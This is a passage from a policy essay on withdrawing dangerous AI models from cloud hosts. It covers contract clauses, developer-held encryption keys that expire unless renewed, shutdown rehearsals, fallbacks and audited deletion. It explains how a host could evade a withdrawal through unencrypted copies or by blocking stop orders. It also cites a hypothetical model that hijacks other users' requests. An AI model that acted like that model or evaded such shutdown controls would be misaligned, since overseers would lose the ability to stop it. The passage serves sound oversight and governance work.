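A host might still choose to miss the deadline and pay the penalty. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett raise this problem for agreements between developers and suggest penalties large enough, and tied closely enough to revenue, to make a breach prohibitively expensive. If a host earns $1 million a day from a model and the penalty is $100,000 a day, it still keeps $900,000 a day by continuing to host the model. But US courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, so the contract should also provide for a court order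 requiring the host to stop offering the model.

**Derived models and resellers.** The host should keep a list of every fine-tuned version, stop them all when it stops the original, and require the same of any reseller that holds a copy. Customers who paid for fine-tuning will object that their version is harmless, so the developer could offer to test it and let them resume using it if it lacks the dangerous capability. Distilled models are harder to find, and it may be fairer to test the known ones and stop only those that fail.

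**No damages for a stop made in good faith.** Neither company should be able to claim lost profits from the other over an honest mistake about the danger. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a company isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The host will object to refunding customers for the developer's error, so the developer could pay for refunds of unused prepaid service, with the amount fixed in advance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest developers could also pool such losses in a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do.

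**Deletion with evidence.** After a permanent withdrawal, the host should delete its copies by a fixed date and let an auditor examine how it deleted them. The host may object that it needs a copy to defend itself in court. An independent custodian could hold one encrypted copy for investigators, on machines that can't serve the model to customers.

The right to withdraw a model would need **priority over any IP licence**. Otherwise, a host could stop selling the model under the hosting contract and resume under a separate licence. Microsoft would object that it gave up exclusivity over OpenAI's models in exchange for predictable access. OpenAI could offer to suspend Microsoft's rights to only the dangerous model, and to supply a replacement or extend the licence. It would probably have to compensate Microsoft for this concession, since Microsoft has no need to reopen the agreement.

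### Keys that the developer can refuse to renew

A developer can reduce its dependence on the host's cooperation by delivering the weights in encrypted form and keeping control of the key. This relies on confidential computing, a set of hardware features that prevent even a machine's owner from reading what a program has in memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and Anthropic, explains how to run a model this way. With a time limit added, the process would be:

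1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the host stores only the encrypted file.
2. The host starts a small loading program in a protected area of its machine.
3. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running there. This is called attestation. The statement includes a one-time public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the loading program can read.
4. The developer's key service checks the statement against a list of approved programs. If the program is on the list, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the one-time key and sends it.
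5. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and begins to serve the model.
6. After a fixed period, the program asks for a renewal. If it doesn't get one, it erases the key and the decrypted weights, and the model stops.

To withdraw the model, the developer refuses all renewals. The time limit has to be part of the loading program, because the program doesn't need the key again once the weights are in memory. The program also needs a clock that the host can't turn back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights, which would prevent new copies from starting but would not stop the ones already running.

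Both companies must be able to inspect the program's source code and check that the finished program matches it. Otherwise, the host could add a function that leaks the weights, or the developer could add one that leaks customers' prompts. On Bedrock, this arrangement would let Anthropic stop Claude without gaining access to AWS's accounts or customers' prompts.

The developer can run the key service in its own account on the host's cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this the most convenient place, but anyone who took over the account could change the rules and release the key. A machine that the developer runs outside the host's cloud suits a withdrawal better because the host doesn't control it, but customers then depend on the connection between the two companies. The service could also run inside the protected area on the host's machines, which keeps the key safest from thieves.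 It must then require the developer's permission for each renewal, or the developer would lose the ability to refuse.

### One-hour and 24-hour keys

Suppose every copy of a model uses a one-hour key and renews it just before it expires, the renewals are spread evenly over the hour, and nobody has an unencrypted copy. If the developer refuses all renewals from 2:00 pm, a copy that renewed at 1:59 can run until 2:59. About half the copies stop by 2:30, and all of them by 3:00.

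The same thing happens if the key service fails at 2:00 instead. An outage of more than an hour therefore cuts off every customer, including hospitals, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

| | One-hour keys | 24-hour keys |
|---|---|---|
| Longest that any copy serves after a refusal | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Failure of the key service that stops every customer | Over 1 hour | Over 24 hours |
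| Failure that stops nobody, if copies renew halfway through each period | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 12 hours |

Keys that stay valid longer give engineers more time to repair the key service, but they also give someone using the model to design a pathogen more time to finish. The developer could run key services at several sites to make a complete failure less likely. It would then have to ensure that every site refused renewals during a withdrawal, since one that missed the instruction could keep the whole model running.

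The developer could also combine 24-hour keys with a signed stop order that the loading program carries out immediately. The model would then stop within minutes if the host cooperates, or within a day if the host blocks the order. This seems the best compromise for most customers, because it makes ordinary faults tolerable and still limits how long a host can refuse to stop the model.

These measures fail if the host has an unencrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the protection. Encrypting a model that a cloud already holds leaves older copies unencrypted, so the developer has to start by encrypting a new model before delivering it. Fine-tuning would also have to take place inside a protected area, or the host would end up with an unencrypted derived model.

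Withholding keys also fails against a host that is entitled to unencrypted weights. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's weights and to the code that runs them. If those rights include an unencrypted copy, Microsoft can load it into its own software, which needs no key from OpenAI. Azure would then continue to serve the model even if OpenAI refused every key renewal. Sending Microsoft only encrypted weights might lead to a lawsuit over the key. Before it could rely on keys, OpenAI would have to change the licence, at least for future models.

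### How much of this is in use

The hardware and some commercial services exist, but no partner cloud is publicly known to serve a frontier model under keys that its developer can refuse to renew. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says the company was working on a system with a trusted loading program and a key service, but was "still early in this work". The system was meant to protect the weights from theft and users' data from exposure, and the paper does not mention withdrawal. Because not every AI chip fully supported confidential computing, Anthropic expected to keep relying on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates customers' machines from one another.

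Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service that runs models in protected virtual machines, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. The service is meant to protect privacy, and Cohere's *Security Model* explains that neither the infrastructure provider nor Cohere should be able to read a customer's prompts. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design that keeps a model's weights from the administrators of the machines it runs on. The design does not protect against physical attack or a compromised administrator of the key service. Physical attack matters here because the host owns the building and the chips. Keys held by the developer would secure a withdrawal against a slow or reluctant host, but perhaps not against one prepared to attack its own hardware.

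Support for confidential computing also varies between chips. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article, reports that Google's own AI chips did not yet support it. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, so it might have to leave some copies of its models unprotected or stop using the chips they run on. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives about a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services built on this kind of protection by mid-2027. Such services could make developer-held keys much easier to introduce, but neither company would have to use those keys to withdraw models.

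### Rehearsals and fallback models

Companies can rehearse a withdrawal without any new hardware. The developer would send a real notice to each host, preferably at night or on a weekend, and record how long it took for:

- someone at the host with authority to act to acknowledge the notice
- every address, model name and region to refuse new requests
- the last agent session and batch of queued requests to end
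- listed customers to be working on a replacement.

The first rehearsals could use a test model that the host has deployed in the same way as its commercial models. Later rehearsals could use a model that is about to be retired, so that customers lose access only a few hours early. The companies should publish the slowest result for each host, because an average would hide a failure in one region, such as a name that someone forgot to block.

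Rehearsals would also show who is willing to decide. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that begins hijacking other users' requests overnight. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down. They also point to Toyota, where any worker on the production line can stop it. A written rule allowing the person on duty to stop a run before seeking approval might have prevented much of OpenAI's delay in stopping the training run of 20 September.

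A developer can withdraw a model more easily if customers have something to switch to. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. The switch can be automatic. Anthropic, for example, sends Claude Opus 4.8 the requests that Fable 5 blocks.

An older model may have a lower limit on document length than the newer one, so customers need to test their software on it beforehand. It may also have the same dangerous capability as the withdrawn model. In the hijacking example, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked that model for the same behaviour. The host also needs enough machines to run the fallback, though withdrawing the newer model will have freed some.

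### Confirmation and proof of deletion

An auditor could use the key service's records to confirm much of a withdrawal. If every copy needs a key, the auditor can check that the service issued none after the refusal and that all earlier keys have expired. These records would be far better evidence than a public error message because they would also cover copies the public can't reach, but they would not reveal an unencrypted copy.

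If the developer doesn't hold the keys, an auditor could examine how the host's machines are being used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers already collect much of the data an auditor would need, because they use it for billing and maintenance. They cite a study in which researchers used technical data on more than 3,000 jobs to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They caution that real data centres are more varied and that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high.

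Usage data is even less suited to checking a withdrawal. If AWS replaced Fable 5 with a similar Claude model, its machines might look just as busy. A large drop in activity would support the claim that a model had stopped running, but it could not rule out a few remaining copies.

Proof of deletion works best if the weights were never unencrypted outside a protected area. The developer can then destroy every copy of the key, which makes even a forgotten backup unreadable. The auditor has to verify that a few keys were destroyed instead of searching every disk. If a custodian keeps a copy of the weights for investigators, that copy needs a different key.

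If a host has held the weights unencrypted, the auditor could search its storage for copies using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Alaga and Schuett propose that clouds use hashes to check that a developer deploys the same model that auditors tested, and the same check could find exact copies of a withdrawn model. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so the search would miss fine-tuned or compressed versions. It would also miss copies on machines the auditor didn't search. A search that found nothing would therefore give the developer reasonable grounds for confidence, but not proof, that no copy remains. The developer should also ask for a signed statement that makes the host heavily liable if another copy turns up.

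### Three proposals and the events of 2026

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers and clouds share a plan listing who decides, who acts and when each must inform the other. The June suspension supports this recommendation, since deciding to remove Fable 5 took at least as long as removing it. A plan with an agreed threshold for removal would have addressed the time spent deciding. Their fear that companies would hesitate to withdraw models that customers depend on remains untested, because Fable 5 was so new that customers had had little time to depend on it.

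Heim and colleagues see clouds as intermediaries that could secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules by cutting off computing power. They wrote mainly about developers that rent machines. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, though they thought the same roles might help there. Bedrock is such a service, and because AWS runs the model itself, it can enforce a withdrawal there more directly than they assumed. Amazon's several roles in the June events also exposed a conflict of interest that their scheme would have to manage, so a regulator that relied on clouds for verification would need someone else to check them.

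Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers also pause work on similar models and restrict access to those already on sale. They describe four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause.
- All of them hire the same auditor, who decides when they must pause.
- The law requires it.

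They consider the voluntary version the easiest to achieve and the least desirable. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was required to stop if the other did.

The Fable 5 case shows how much a coordinated scheme would depend on its threshold for triggering a pause. If Amazon's finding had triggered such a scheme, it could also have taken the eight other models in Anthropic's comparison, including some from competitors, off the market over what Anthropic considered routine security work. Alaga and Schuett say that the threshold should be very high, and warn that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals.

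Coordination may also be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a US court could treat an agreement between competitors to stop releasing products as automatically unlawful, without considering its benefits. Notification duties, checks and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help prove that the companies had an agreement. Felstead considers the shared auditor easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another company's products. A contract that only lets a developer recall its own model should carry much less risk. A cloud that competes with the developer should avoid promising in the same contract to withdraw its own similar models.

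### The case against an easy switch

A key service that can stop a dangerous model everywhere could also be misused to stop a safe one. A disgruntled employee or a hacker who gained control of it could cut off thousands of businesses from the model at once, and the developer could threaten to do the same in a dispute over prices. Requiring two people to approve any refusal to renew a key would make abuse harder, as would having an independent organisation run a second key service. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was exploring key services run by independent parties, though for confidentiality purposes. If a copy could renew its key from either service, the developer could no longer stop the model on its own. If a copy needed both, either organisation could stop it, and a failure at either would interrupt service to customers.

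Governments could also coerce whoever holds the keys. If the developer holds them, an official would need to pressure only one company to cut off a model worldwide, including in countries that rely on it and have no say in the decision. This is a serious objection, but the keys would add little to the US government's power over the main commercial clouds, as the June order showed. The risk would grow much more for copies now out of the developer's reach, such as those on a foreign government's own machines. Such customers have good reason to refuse a remote shutoff, and a developer should then decide whether to supply them with a model it can't recall.

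A mistaken stop is most likely to hurt people who had no part in the decision, such as patients at a hospital that uses the model to read scans. An allowlist could keep access open for safety-critical customers, and the host could run separate copies for them with longer-lasting keys. If the model is in fact dangerous, these exceptions leave it running, and hackers might break into the accounts that stay open. A hospital's access could be limited to reading scans, which would give a hacker less to steal.

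Restarting a model after a mistake should be harder than stopping it. If a stop expired after a week, the dangerous model could return before the developer found the fault. If it never expired, the developer could use a false alarm to end a contract it disliked. The contract could require the independent reviewer to decide within a week whether the trigger was met, with the model staying off until then. Customers could lose up to a week of service to a false alarm, which would be serious for a business with no fallback but minor compared with an epidemic.
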